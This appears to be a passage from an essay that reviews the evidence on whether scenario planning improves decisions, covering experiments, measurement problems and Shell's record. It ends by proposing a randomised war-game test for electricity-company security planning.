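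The finding about decision quality is weaker than it sounds because the students rated their own decisions, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. Goodwin's students thought scenarios had helped them even though their forecasts had become worse.

In an experiment reported in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a multi-round business game in which they could succeed only by abandoning their old strategy. Players who first imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy.

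This is the most encouraging result for security planners, who often have to give up a defence that used to work. A similar prompt to change might have helped the British health department before 2020, when it was still planning for influenza. But the game rewarded switching, so anything that made players more willing to switch would have improved their results. A fair test would add a second version in which the old strategy remains best. If scenario users switched in that version too, the method would be encouraging change rather than improving judgement.

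The information people receive before a workshop can also steer the result. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which researchers gave managers, executives and students real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views could dramatically alter how participants saw the future and which scenarios they developed. If the operator's workshop opened with a police briefing on sabotage, the group would probably write four scenarios about sabotage and none about a faulty batch of transformers.

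### Why success is hard to measure

By 1981 about 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. Researchers might try to test whether scenarios help by checking whether those companies did better.

One reason it is hard to test whether scenario planning improves decisions is that most of the dangers in scenarios do not occur. Suppose 100 electricity companies use scenarios and 100 do not, and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing several transformers within five years. Suppose also that using scenarios halves the chance of being unprepared for such a loss, from 60 to 30 per cent. About 20 companies in each group would lose transformers, and six of the scenario users would be unprepared, compared with 12 of the others. That would be a large benefit, but even with 200 companies followed for five years, a difference of six could be luck. With ten companies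 in each group, the difference would be too small to notice.

An adversary makes the record even harder to interpret. If the operator builds walls around its transformers and the neighbour's agents then attack nothing, an outside observer can't tell whether the walls deterred them or whether they never planned to attack and the money was wasted.

Companies also choose whether to use scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits. The method might have caused the success, but profitable companies can also more easily afford planning departments. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and found that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy in public bodies when they lack support or do not fit the organisation. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful project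 with a failed one and argues that interviews beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation is. If consultants then work mainly with receptive clients, their success rate will be a poor guide to results in other organisations.

The remaining evidence is the famous cases, nearly all of which are successes. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such stories extremely weak evidence, because they do not show where the method fails or how it works, and recommends studying failures as well. Even the facts of the best-known case are uncertain. Wack thought that parts of Shell had acted on the 1972 scenarios, whereas Schoemaker and Phadnis write that the company ignored its first scenarios. They add that Shell later failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, although its planners had imagined the Soviet Union opening up. The Pentagon and Mikhail Gorbachev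 did not foresee the fall either. Shell's record can therefore be used to promote scenario planning or to dismiss it, depending on whether one cites the oil shock or the Berlin Wall.

Researchers also struggle to identify which part of the method matters. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most writers explain how to run a scenario project and assert that it works, but rarely show how each recommended step leads to a result. A workshop combines reading, discussion, storytelling and a day away from the office, so if participants change their minds, any of these could be the reason.

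### A test for security planning

These experiments did not test planners against an adversary who adapts to their choices. They also did not compare coherent scenarios with incoherent ones, so they do not show whether a consistency check is worth the effort. Polyscene's retrospective test does not show this either, because it compared the program's scenarios with later wars and did not examine the decisions of people who had used them.

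A group of electricity companies could run a more useful test. It could randomly assign 60 teams of managers to three groups and give each team a day to prepare. The first group would build scenarios and check them for coherence, the second would build scenarios without the check, and the third would discuss the same background material in an ordinary meeting. Every team would then write a plan and play the same war game against an opponent who could choose any move. Judges who did not know how each team had prepared would record how many customers lost power and how much each team spent.

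Half the games should reward keeping the existing plan, so that a team could not win just by changing it. Before the game, the organisers should ask each team which dangers it has considered and what range of losses it expects. They could then see whether scenarios had broadened the team's thinking without improving its choices. A second game a year later would show whether any benefit had lasted.

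Twenty teams in each group might still be too few to detect a modest benefit, and Derbyshire and colleagues warn that the required sample grows quickly when researchers try to separate the effects of individual steps and settings. Performance in a game may not carry over to a real attack. But the companies already pay for workshops and exercises, so the main extra work would be assigning teams at random and keeping score.
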